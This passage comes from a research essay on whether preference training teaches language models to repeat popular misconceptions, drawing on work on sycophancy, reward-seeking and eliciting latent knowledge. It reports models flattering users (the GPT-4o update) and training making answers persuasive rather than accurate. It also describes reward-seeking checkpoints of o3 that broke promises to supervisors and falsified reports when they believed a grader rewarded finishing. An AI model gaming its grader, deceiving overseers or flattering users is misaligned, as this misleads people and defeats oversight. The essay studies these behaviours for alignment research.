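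*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team that many companies also have to cut long inputs. The team added that real raters can't read a long article before every vote, so a reward model without the story is a realistic stand-in. This describes some raters fairly, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack the story too. The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose inputs were cut less severely, so part of the original finding still stands.

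After the corrections, the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that training made answers more persuasive when neither the model nor the reward had access to the facts, and more accurate when both did. Raters who believe the ten-per-cent myth and don't look it up are closer to the first situation. But the experiment could not have produced deference to majority belief, because its questions were about particular stories and nobody had a prior opinion on them.

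### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The formulas at the start of this section assume that training can change the answer to one question without affecting any other. In practice, all prompts share the same parameters, so training on one question can change the answers to others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examines how wrong labels affect training when parameters are shared.

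In this work, the votes come from the model rather than from people. It writes 16 solutions to a math problem, and training rewards those that reach the most common final answer. Wilson and colleagues compared the resulting change to the model's parameters with the change from rewarding answers known to be correct. They measured similarity as a cosine, which is 1 if the two changes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. After correcting for the limited number of prompts, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models tested, even though the majority answer was often wrong.

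This works because any one prompt has little influence. At normal batch sizes, a prompt's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that prompt. In the first batch of one run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those prompts because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong labels.

Wrong labels cancel only if they push in different directions. A hundred steps of equal length in random directions end up about ten steps from the starting point, whereas a hundred steps in the same direction end up a hundred away. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels in two ways. They flipped some at random, and flipped others by a rule that favoured short wrong solutions over long correct ones:

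| Labels flipped | Cosine, flipped at random | Cosine, flipped by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. Random label flips slow learning but don't change its direction. When the rule flipped 30% of the labels, however, training pushed the model away from the correct answers.

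A preference for agreeable answers resembles the rule, because it favours the same kind of answer whether the prompt is about brains, tax or poetry. Popular errors may be more like the random flips. A vote for the ten-per-cent myth and a vote for the myth about dyslexia teach the model different things, and neither has much bearing on other questions. If so, preference training should teach sycophancy more readily than a scattered collection of myths, and the table based on Shapira and colleagues' formula overstates how far a myth would spread if it came up in only a few prompts.

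This reassurance could fail in two ways. If a thousand users ask about the same myth, the errors on those prompts point in the same direction and will accumulate. Popular errors on different subjects might also have something in common, such as the style of a well-known saying, so that the model learns a general habit of giving the familiar answer. Wilson and colleagues themselves name widely shared misconceptions as a case where checking answers against the truth should help most.

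Nobody has measured which of these describes human votes on myths. A researcher could do so with the same method, by comparing the updates from people's votes on many unrelated myths with the updates from correct labels and checking whether the differences point in the same direction.

The experiments also covered only mathematics. Even an ordinary reward model, whose errors did share a direction, produced an update with a cosine of 0.98. Small differences can still matter over a whole run. The model trained on its own majority votes had a correct most common answer on 77% of a set of test problems, compared with 85% for the model trained on correct answers.

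### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made its answers more agreeable. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was one of several changes. Others concerned memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores agreeing with a mistaken user 0.3 below correcting them, while the clicks score it 0.6 above. If the clicks have a weight of 20% and the primary signal has the rest, the combined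 gap is −0.12 and training still favours correction. If the scores stay the same but the clicks' weight rises to 40%, the gap is +0.06 and training favours agreement.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good but included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small share of users tried it and seemed to like it, so the company decided to release it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training, so it was poorly suited to revealing a problem with them.

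The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Thumbs-up clicks are a clear case of author-coupled labelling, since users judge replies to their own messages. OpenAI describes a general tendency to side with whoever is asking, as one would expect from such votes. It does not mention any increase in popular errors. The company calls its analysis an early assessment and gives no results for a version trained without the clicks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the clicks caused.

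## Whether trained models follow truth, the user or the crowd

The GPT-4o update made a model side with its users, which is one way a model can come to repeat a popular error. It may also copy the error from pretraining text, guess because it lacks the answer, or have learned from raters' votes to give the answer most of them believe. Research on reinforcement learning adds a fifth possibility, in which the model predicts which answer its grader will reward and gives that answer.

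*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. The grader is whatever process scores the model, such as a reward model in training or an automatic check in a test. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should output an even number and answers 4.

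Reward-seeking can look exactly like majority deference. But a model can earn high rewards without representing its grader, as Højmark and colleagues point out. If training on votes has only made the model more likely to repeat the ten-per-cent myth, it will keep doing so no matter who is grading. A reward-seeking model would repeat the myth only while it represented the grader as believing it, and would switch to the truth if it learned that the grader had an answer key.

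### What each explanation predicts

To tell the five explanations apart, a researcher has to vary the user's belief, the raters' belief and the truth separately. Cases where the user and most raters are both right don't help much, because nearly every explanation then predicts a true answer. The other cases are more informative:

| Explanation | Raters wrong, user right | Raters wrong, user wrong | Raters right, user wrong |
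|---|---|---|---|
| Majority deference | False | False | True |
| Sycophancy | True | False | False |
| Error from pretraining text | False if the text is wrong | False if the text is wrong | True if the text is right |
| Ignorance | Unstable, may follow the user | Unstable, may follow the user | Unstable, may follow the user |
| Reward-seeking, grader taken to be a typical rater | False | False | True |
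| Reward-seeking, grader taken to be the user | True | False | False |
| Reward-seeking, grader taken to have an answer key | True | True | True |

The last three rows show why reward-seeking is hard to detect. A reward-seeking model gives the same answers as a majority-deferring, sycophantic or honest model, depending on what it believes its grader to be. To identify it, a researcher has to keep the question the same and change what the model believes about its grader, because no choice of questions is enough to distinguish it from the others.

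Repeating errors from pretraining text and deferring to what most raters believe produce different answers only where the text and the raters disagree. If most web pages debunk the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains, but most raters still believe it, a model that copies its pretraining text should usually get the answer right, while a model that defers to its raters should get it wrong.

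A good test also includes popular beliefs that are true, such as the belief that brushing your teeth helps to prevent decay. If the test contained only myths, a model that had learned to contradict anything resembling folk wisdom would get a near-perfect score, even though it would also deny that brushing helps.

The same model may also fit different rows in different settings. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. They suggest that a model might rely on simple habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training.

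### The early evidence from TruthfulQA

The best-known test of popular errors is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. They wrote its 817 questions, which span 38 categories including health, law and finance, so that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. None of the models they tested had gone through preference training.

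The largest models were generally the least truthful. If ignorance caused the false answers, larger models should have done better, since they know more. When the researchers edited the questions slightly to make them ordinary trivia, the larger models did do better. They concluded that the models were imitating falsehoods common in human writing, and that larger models could imitate them more faithfully. This is good evidence for the pretraining explanation, at least for models of that period.

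Preference training then improved the scores. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The gain was just as large on the questions that were not chosen to fool GPT-3. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a similar pattern. The pretrained model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after training on human feedback.

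Scores rose on a test built from misconceptions. They should have fallen if the main effect of votes were to teach a model whatever most people believe, so these results count against that explanation.

But the results don't rule out majority deference, because TruthfulQA tests for errors that some people make, which most of OpenAI's contractors may not have made. A contractor who knows that a broken mirror does not bring bad luck will vote for the true answer, and deferring to a majority of such contractors would raise the score. The models had also learned from written demonstrations before they learned from votes, so part of the gain may come from the demonstrations. TruthfulQA also counts a refusal to comment as truthful, so InstructGPT's result for answers that were both truthful and informative is more useful than a truthfulness score alone.

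The improvement is harder to reconcile with *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical paper about confident fabrication. DeVilling borrows Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, speech produced without regard for whether it is true, and argues that preference training rewards seeming to know. This differs from deference to a crowd, because a speaker who is indifferent to truth has no more reason to repeat a common error than to invent a new one. DeVilling describes a reward in which truth plays no part, which is too strong, because Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer truthful answers. A weaker version, in which the reward depends on both truth and a confident tone, fits the evidence better.

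DeVilling also distinguishes a model's internal confidence from the confidence it expresses. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence is calibrated, but if it states all 50 answers without qualification, a user can't tell which ones to doubt. The same problem affects tests of popular errors. A model that assigns a 55% probability to the myth and 45% to the truth may state the myth without qualification every time, and a researcher who looks only at the answers would mistake its uncertainty for firm deference. Measuring the probabilities would avoid this mistake.

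### Problems with old scores

TruthfulQA scores are now mostly of historical interest. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so later models may have seen them in pretraining. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner et al., 2025) also reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, by exploiting regularities in how the answers were written. An official revision with two choices per question came out the same year.

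*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models well. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The survey adds that results on sycophancy depend on how researchers construct the task. A difference of a few points between two models on a misconception test is therefore weak evidence that one of them follows the truth more closely.

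The rise after preference training was larger than that, and it appeared between versions of the same model. Later contamination doesn't explain InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 very well, since both started from the same kind of pretraining. Contamination would be a much bigger concern if someone used a high score in 2026 as evidence that a model rejects popular errors in general.

### Debunking when the user sounds sure

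A more informative design keeps the false claim fixed and changes how the user presents it. The testing company Giskard tested models from several leading developers this way in 2025. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, it reports asking about dubious claims in tones ranging from a tentative "I've heard that" to complete certainty or an appeal to a teacher. A confident tone reduced the models' success at debunking by up to 15%, though some of Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models in the test resisted the effect.

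Majority deference can't explain that drop. The claim was equally popular in every version of the prompt, so a model that followed the crowd should have given the same answer each time. Either sycophancy or ignorance could explain it. Majority deference might explain the errors that remain when the user is tentative, but those errors might equally come from the pretraining text.

Giskard also found that a model's popularity with users was a poor guide to its reliability, since some models that ranked high in public votes did badly on factual tests. Several of them did worse when told to be brief, probably because correcting an error takes more words than making one. Neither finding shows that votes cause popular errors.

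Models can also focus on whether a belief is true when the user is only asking whether they hold it. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) had a user state a belief and then ask whether the user held it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o got 98.2% of these questions right when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models often responded to the falsehood, whereas a purely sycophantic model would have confirmed that the user believed it.

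The models of 2025 did not consistently follow either the user or the truth. They often corrected false claims without being asked, but deferred to the user more often when the user sounded sure. Newer models may behave differently, so these results are not a reliable guide to the size of the effects in them.

### Opinions that narrow towards one group

Some of the clearest evidence that training pulls answers towards a dominant view comes from questions with no correct answer. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups.

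The models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans more than the pretrained models did. One of them, text-davinci-003, had also lost most of the variety of opinion found in any real group. It gave approval of Joe Biden a probability above 99%, although no demographic group is nearly that unanimous. Santurkar and colleagues say such models express the dominant viewpoint of certain groups.

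Strong optimisation could produce this exaggeration. Suppose the base policy is evenly split and 60% of raters favour one side. A KL penalty with a weight of about 0.09 (a β of about 11) is light enough to let that side reach 99% of answers, and developers often use weights that small or smaller. We would therefore expect majority deference to produce such exaggeration.

It is less clear whose majority this was. The model's views were closest to those of one part of the public, and most Americans held different views on many questions. The raters may have shared the model's views, but the study did not poll them. Written instructions, the choice of prompts or the pretraining text could also have produced the lean. Fulay and colleagues found a left-leaning tendency even in reward models trained on true and false statements.

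*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) found a similar narrowing in several other model families. The pretrained versions matched the spread of human answers better than the aligned versions did. Slocum and colleagues' work on optimisation pressure gives a mechanism, so the narrowing is probably real.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner found in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) that the order and labels of survey options strongly influenced models' answers. When they randomised the order to correct for this, many models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options. A model that answers this way will seem to resemble whichever group is most divided. This undermines claims about whose opinions a pretrained model holds, and so weakens the baseline for measuring the effect of preference training.

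*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models often gave different answers when they could reply freely instead of choosing an option. Text-davinci-003's near-certainty about Biden may therefore be weak evidence of what it would have written in an ordinary conversation. Even a sound measurement of a model's opinions would not show whether it defers to the majority on facts, because a model may take the majority's side on a tax when nothing else decides the matter and still reject the majority's view of the brain.

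### Reporting what is true or predicting what people will conclude

A model could contain accurate information about the brain and still give the false answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu analysed this kind of gap in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Latent knowledge is information that a model has and uses but may not include in its answers.

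The report imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, so that the picture still shows the diamond in place. The system has predicted all this, and the owners ask it whether the diamond is still there. Training might have produced either of two ways to answer:

- A direct translator looks up what the system has represented about the diamond and puts it into words. It answers no.
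- A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would conclude. It answers yes.

A model that reports the truth and a model that simulates human judgment give the same answers, and earn the same rewards, on any question that people can judge correctly. Training on such questions doesn't distinguish between them, so a developer could see perfect results and still end up with the simulator. Giving people better tools doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the model can learn to simulate people who have those tools.

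When most raters share a mistaken belief, training on their answers favours the simulator over the direct translator. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 factual questions and rewards whichever answer most raters believe, and the majority is right on 950 of them. The direct translator matches the majority 950 times and the simulator 1,000 times. Removing the 50 questions the majority gets wrong leaves the two tied, but it does not make the training favour the direct translator.

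The simulator's behavior in the diamond story resembles majority deference, with two differences. First, the simulator predicts what a person would conclude from limited evidence, and that person could not discover the theft with any amount of effort, whereas a rater who believes the ten-per-cent myth could look it up. Second, majority deference doesn't require the model to simulate anybody. The model may have learned only that certain sentences win votes, which would not help it answer questions about a new myth that the raters also believe. A simulator with a good enough picture of the raters' beliefs would get the new myth wrong too.

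The difference affects how a developer should respond. If a model has absorbed a few dozen myths, the developer can correct it on those myths. But a model that simulates its raters may only learn from corrected votes that the raters are better informed on those subjects.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing for a simulator than the misconception tests do, because it changes the model's beliefs about its grader. A "belief" here is a claim the model states and acts on.

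Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants would not work well, because the model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and give the answer it expects the testers to like. One model in the paper reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers instead trained models on invented documents. For each belief, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true. A language model extracted the facts and turned them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what somebody wanted but not how AI models behaved, so that the trained models could not just imitate behaviour they had read about.

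The researchers first tried instilling one preference at a time, but this failed. The models trained to please a known party changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, when given documents saying that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership wanted it too.

The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of a model reads that the grader wants a style of code called list comprehensions and that users want ordinary loops. A second copy reads the reverse. The measure is

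grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (the same share when users want them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers did the same for the choice of quotation marks and the handling of errors. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an imaginary EU law.

They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairings, three coding features and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one in every pairing that included the grader. In the other pairings, the gap changed little. The growth was clearest on short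 Python problems and on a task about promises, and weaker on two other sets of tasks.

In the task about promises, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, but it can't finish the work without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Promises broken, grader said to reward finishing | Promises broken, grader said to reward honesty |
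|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader was said to reward finishing, and the late checkpoint's were about 68 times as high. The rate in each condition is less reliable than the gap between conditions, because documents that discussed honesty heavily seem to have made the early checkpoint more honest in both. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

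The method also passed most of its checks. Models trained to please the grader, users or the leadership showed the expected gap on short Python problems, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model. In another check, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on coding tests raised its average gap on the comprehension feature from 33 to 86 percentage points.

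The "users" in the documents are the worldwide community of developers rather than the person in the conversation, and the documents present their preference as a consensus. This makes the experiment relevant to whether models follow the crowd. When that consensus conflicted with the grader, the later checkpoints followed the grader more. A reward-seeking model may therefore follow the crowd only when the crowd appears to be the grader.

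This evidence does not directly answer the ten-per-cent question. The grader in the documents was an automatic program, and coding style has no true answer. The honesty tasks concern what the model does to finish its work, not what it tells people about the world. The late checkpoint also had no safety training, so the finished o3 may have behaved differently.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find it. This was a project for a short course, and Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, so the two results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that this kind of training doesn't always make a model more attentive to its grader.

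### Why varied training might favour a general strategy

Researchers have begun to ask when to expect training to produce a general strategy, such as pleasing the grader, rather than a collection of separate habits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how a trait spreads under selection. The equation relates the change in a trait to its covariance with success, much as Shapira and colleagues' theorem relates the change in a behaviour to its covariance with reward.

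In the paper's simplest experiment, a small artificial policy chose among a fixed set of actions, and the reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Actions could also have a trait that did not affect the reward but was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If none of the available actions had the trait, it could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

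The same mechanism could make popular answers more common even if the grader had a perfect answer key. Suppose that each question has a popular answer and an unpopular one, that the popular answer is right on 70% of questions, and that the model starts by giving each half the time. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, training at β = 1 raises the probability of the correct answer to 73% on every question. Popular answers then make up about 59% of the total, because most of them are correct. This is harmless on the training questions, where popular answers become more common only because accuracy rises. But if the model learned to choose the popular answer as a shortcut, it would also do so on questions where the crowd is wrong.

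Which lesson a model learns may depend on how varied its training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

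As a simplified example, suppose that each training step multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.1, and that training lasts 100 steps. If every step uses the same kind of task, a habit specific to that task and a general strategy of pleasing the grader grow by the same factor, so whichever was more common at the start remains more common. If the steps are spread over 100 kinds of task, each specific habit grows by a factor of only 1.1, while the general strategy benefits from every step and grows by a factor of almost 14,000. Even if the general strategy began 10,000 times rarer than each habit, it would end up slightly more common.

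An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, explores the same hypothesis with a toy model. In that model, more varied training could also offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

Preference training covers a very wide range of subjects, so the argument should apply to it. Pleasing the raters works across subjects, but so does telling the truth, wherever the raters know the answer or look it up. The two strategies earn different rewards only where raters are wrong. If that happens on 5% of questions, with a reward gap of 0.41 each time, following the raters gains an average of about 0.02 per question. This advantage is steady but small, and a model that already tends to tell the truth might well keep doing so. The o3 and Olmo results can't settle this, since neither study compared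 varied training with narrow training while holding the rest fixed.

### An experiment that would isolate the crowd

None of these experiments varied what the raters believed, so none of them isolates majority deference. Training two copies of one model on votes from different pools of raters, as suggested earlier, would do so. Suppose that one pool accepts the ten-per-cent claim as often as the Ecuadorian teachers accepted their version of it (72.8%), and the other as rarely as the Americans with many neuroscience courses (14%). If both copies start by giving the myth 30% of the time, everyone votes by belief and β = 1, the results should be as follows:

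| Source of the error | Myth after training on the first pool's votes | Myth after training on the second pool's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' beliefs | 53% | 7% |
| Pretraining text only | 30% | 30% |

The pools would differ in other ways. The neuroscience students might rate more carefully, for example, which would make their model more accurate about everything. So the researcher should also include myths that the second pool believes more often than the first. If the raters' beliefs matter, each copy should do worse than the other on the myths its own pool believes more often. Carefulness alone would make the neuroscience students' copy more accurate on both sets of myths.

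The answers in each pair should match in length and tone, and the test questions should not hint at the user's opinion. The researcher would also check that the original model can identify the correct answer when asked to choose, and repeat the questions with the user stating a true or a false belief. If the copies still differed in all these conditions, neither ignorance nor sycophancy could easily explain the difference.

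The training votes should omit some myths. If the copies differ only on the myths they trained on, they have learned particular claims, but if they also differ on the omitted myths, they have learned something more general about what their raters believe. A preference for familiar wording would not produce a difference on the omitted myths, because it would affect both copies in the same way.

Højmark and colleagues' method could then distinguish a learned habit from reward-seeking. They note that it could measure dispositions other than the one they studied. Researchers would give further copies of the trained model documents in which the grader rewards the commonly believed answer and users want the accurate one, or the reverse. The documents would not mention any myth used in the test. A model that repeats the brain myth out of habit should do so equally often in both conditions, while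 a reward-seeking model should change its answer. Here too, the grader and users would have to favor different answers in the documents. Otherwise the model might infer that users also want the commonly believed answer, or even that this answer is true because so many people accept it.

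## How far the fallacy describes the behaviour

A model that concluded an answer was true because many people accept it would be making an argument from popularity. Preference training could produce the same answer without that reasoning. So before we call the result a fallacy, we need to know whether anyone is inferring truth from popularity, and if so, who. We also need to know whether that inference is a mistake, and philosophers disagree about when it is.

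### The dispute over popularity as evidence

The strictest critics say that popularity is never a good reason to accept a claim. Jansen (2020), in *The people want it*, quotes the philosopher Trudy Govier's view that wide belief in a claim is irrelevant to whether it is rational to accept it. David Godden holds a similar view, but has to explain why some appeals to majority belief seem good, such as the argument that a mushroom is poisonous because most mycologists think so. He argues that this succeeds only because of a further premise about the mycologists' expertise, so it doesn't show that popularity alone is a good reason. Herman and Oswald (2021) note that Godden extends the criticism to appeals to common knowledge, which on this view are no different from appeals to popular opinion.

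Jansen is just as strict about politics. In 2018 Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, backed an end to seasonal clock changes by saying "The people want it, we'll do it." Jansen argues that this kind of appeal lets a politician avoid discussing whether the policy is any good.

Milder critics think popularity can support a claim a little. Douglas Walton's example is a traveller who follows the crowd to find the way out of an unfamiliar station, because the others look like local people and probably know where the exit is. Walton also accepts the argument as weak and provisional without any reason to think the crowd knows, when the claim is uncontroversial and accepting it helps a discussion along. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair call the bare inference from "everyone believes it" to "it is true" outrageous. But they accept that if everybody in a community thinks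 the fish in a nearby lake are contaminated, a visitor has a good reason to think so too. James Freeman treats some appeals to popularity as appeals to common sense.

Dedrick (2019), in *Is an Appeal to Popularity a Fallacy of Popularity?*, defends even the bare inference, provided that the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem hold. More usefully, Dedrick suggests treating those conditions as a checklist for any appeal to popularity. Jansen replies that the people in question may not be more likely to be right than wrong, and that political choices seldom have only two options. Dedrick partly anticipates the second point. "The Chrysler minivan is the best minivan" is either true or false, but judging it means ranking many minivans. A preference vote has only two options, but they are whole answers, which may differ in tone, length and detail, rather than a claim and its denial.

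Part of this dispute is about what counts as an argument from popularity. Godden and Walton could agree that the mycologists are worth listening to and still disagree about whether appealing to them is such an argument. The more substantial disagreement is about whether acceptance of a claim is evidence for it at all, and probability theory helps answer that question.

### How much acceptance should count

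Let A be the fact that most people in group G accept claim T. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds of T after learning A = odds of T before × P(A if T is true) / P(A if T is false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Acceptance supports T only to the extent that people are more likely to accept T if it is true than if it is false. If they are equally likely to accept it in both cases, the ratio is 1 and their acceptance provides no evidence about T.

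Here are three cases with invented numbers:

| Claim, and who is considering it | P(A if true) | P(A if false) | Ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bins go out today, a new resident | 95% | 5% | 19 | 30% | 89% |
| People use ten per cent of their brains, a beginner | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 30% | 34% |
| The same claim, a reader who knows about brain scans | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 1% | 1.2% |

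Neighbours who put their bins out on the wrong day soon discover their mistake, but people who are wrong about the brain get no such correction. A catchy claim about the brain can therefore spread almost as well when it is false. In the last row, a reader who already has strong evidence against the myth should barely change their view on hearing that most people believe it.

For ordinary claims, the ratio may well be fairly high. In the earlier experiment with 1,200 general-knowledge claims, the majority was right about 70% of the time. If it did equally well on true and false claims, the ratio was 70/30, or about 2.3, which is enough to raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 70%. That is hard to reconcile with Govier's view that wide belief is irrelevant. But this ratio is an average over many claims, and a developer would be wrong to apply it to a well-known myth.

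The theorem doesn't supply the ratio. To estimate it, we have to ask how people came to accept the claim. *Consensus Gentium* (Kelly 2011), a chapter on whether widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists, offers a test. The fact that most people accept a claim lets us infer that it is true only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why they accept it. Suppose ten people separately work through a hard calculation and nine of them get 138. The tenth should usually give way, even if she is the best mathematician of the ten, because nine people are unlikely to make the same mistake. If instead one of the nine did the calculation and the other eight copied it, the copying explains their agreement, and 138 deserves no more trust than the one person who worked it out.

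Another of Kelly's examples fits raters rather well. Someone frames a butler so skilfully that everyone else reasonably believes the butler is guilty. The framer knows that everyone else believes this but has no reason to agree, because the planted evidence explains their belief. Raters who heard the ten-per-cent claim from a teacher may be equally reasonable, but a developer who knows how the myth spreads should still give their votes little weight as evidence about the brain.

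### Where an inference could take place

The developer is the first candidate for committing the fallacy. If the false answer wins 60% of the votes and the developer concludes that it is better or more accurate, that is an inference from popularity, which can be fallacious. By Kelly's test, the inference is sound only where truth helps to explain the votes. It often does, because most raters know basic facts such as the capital of Italy. Where raters share a myth or follow a confident tone, other explanations fit the votes as well or better.

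Developers don't always spell this inference out, but Anthropic's 2022 paper on its training method came close. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that Anthropic's researchers hoped varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on cost as a smaller, more intensively checked dataset. This hope was about quality in general rather than any particular fact, but it relied on the crowd being right often enough, and the same crowd often preferred answers with broken links.

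A developer who sets out only to build a model that people like, and says so, also avoids the fallacy, because they have concluded nothing about truth from the votes. They commit it if they cite a higher win rate as proof that the model has become more accurate.

The fallacy describes the reward model poorly. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), reward models learned from populations that disagreed about matters of perspective. With a 75/25 split, they scored the majority's answer higher almost every time, even on questions and subjects outside the training data. With a 55/45 split, they usually exaggerated the majority. The reward model doesn't rely on a premise that the majority is likely to be right, even though its scores look like going along with the crowd. It would have learned the same scores if a computer program had produced the same labels.

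The same reward score can reflect very different amounts of evidence. Suppose 1,000 raters vote and 600 choose the myth. If each had a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, their votes should multiply the odds that the myth is true by 1.5^200, a number with 36 digits. Suppose instead that five raters judged for themselves, three for the myth and two against, and that 199 others copied each of the five. The split is still 600 to 400, but the votes should multiply the odds by only 1.5. The fitted reward gap is 0.41 in both cases. Drawing a conclusion about the brain from it therefore requires an assumption about the raters that the reward model doesn't contain.

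If a trained model asserts that people use only ten per cent of their brains, it has made a false claim but given no reason for it. If asked for a reason, it might invent a study, which would be a different fault. It would commit the fallacy only if it offered the claim's popularity as grounds for believing it, or relied on that popularity in its reasoning. Even a model that reasons about its grader need not do this. The inference "Graders believe the myth, so this answer will score well" may be sound, because its conclusion is about the score, not about whether the myth is true.

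| Who or what | Premise | Conclusion | Could it be the fallacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who treats votes as proof | Most raters preferred the answer | The answer is accurate | Yes |
| Developer who wants a likeable model | Most raters preferred the answer | People will like it | No |
| Reward model | None | None, only a score | No |
| Trained model, plain answer | None | The myth | No, it is a false assertion |
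| Trained model that cites popularity | Most people believe the myth | The myth is true | Yes |
| Trained model that seeks reward | Graders believe the myth | The answer will score well | No |

In the rows marked "No", the majority's belief may still cause the false answer without serving as an argument for it. This can harm the user just as much as a bad argument.

### What the votes are supposed to do

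Whether the developer's inference is a mistake also depends on why the developer asked for votes. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence, or have authority, meaning that what they decide gives the developer a reason to act even if the decision is wrong.

In the first role, the designers can overrule a vote whenever they disagree with it. Coyne puts InstructGPT here, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose raters partly for agreeing with them. If those raters voted for the brain myth, they would be failing to do what the designers wanted. Nobody would be treating the number of votes as proof, so the ad populum charge would not apply.

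The charge of fallacy does apply when votes are used as evidence of fact. Coyne says Condorcet's reasoning may justify reducing several votes to a simple majority in this case. A developer who does this is assuming that the conditions of that reasoning hold, including that raters are more likely to be right than wrong on the question. Coyne therefore recommends choosing raters for their knowledge of the subject.

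Votes can also be evidence of what a community thinks, and false beliefs among the raters don't make them less useful for that purpose. If 60% of a representative sample believe the brain myth, the developer can infer that about 60% of the public believe it. But it would be a mistake to train the model to treat that result as a fact about brains.

Coyne matches the roles to different kinds of question:

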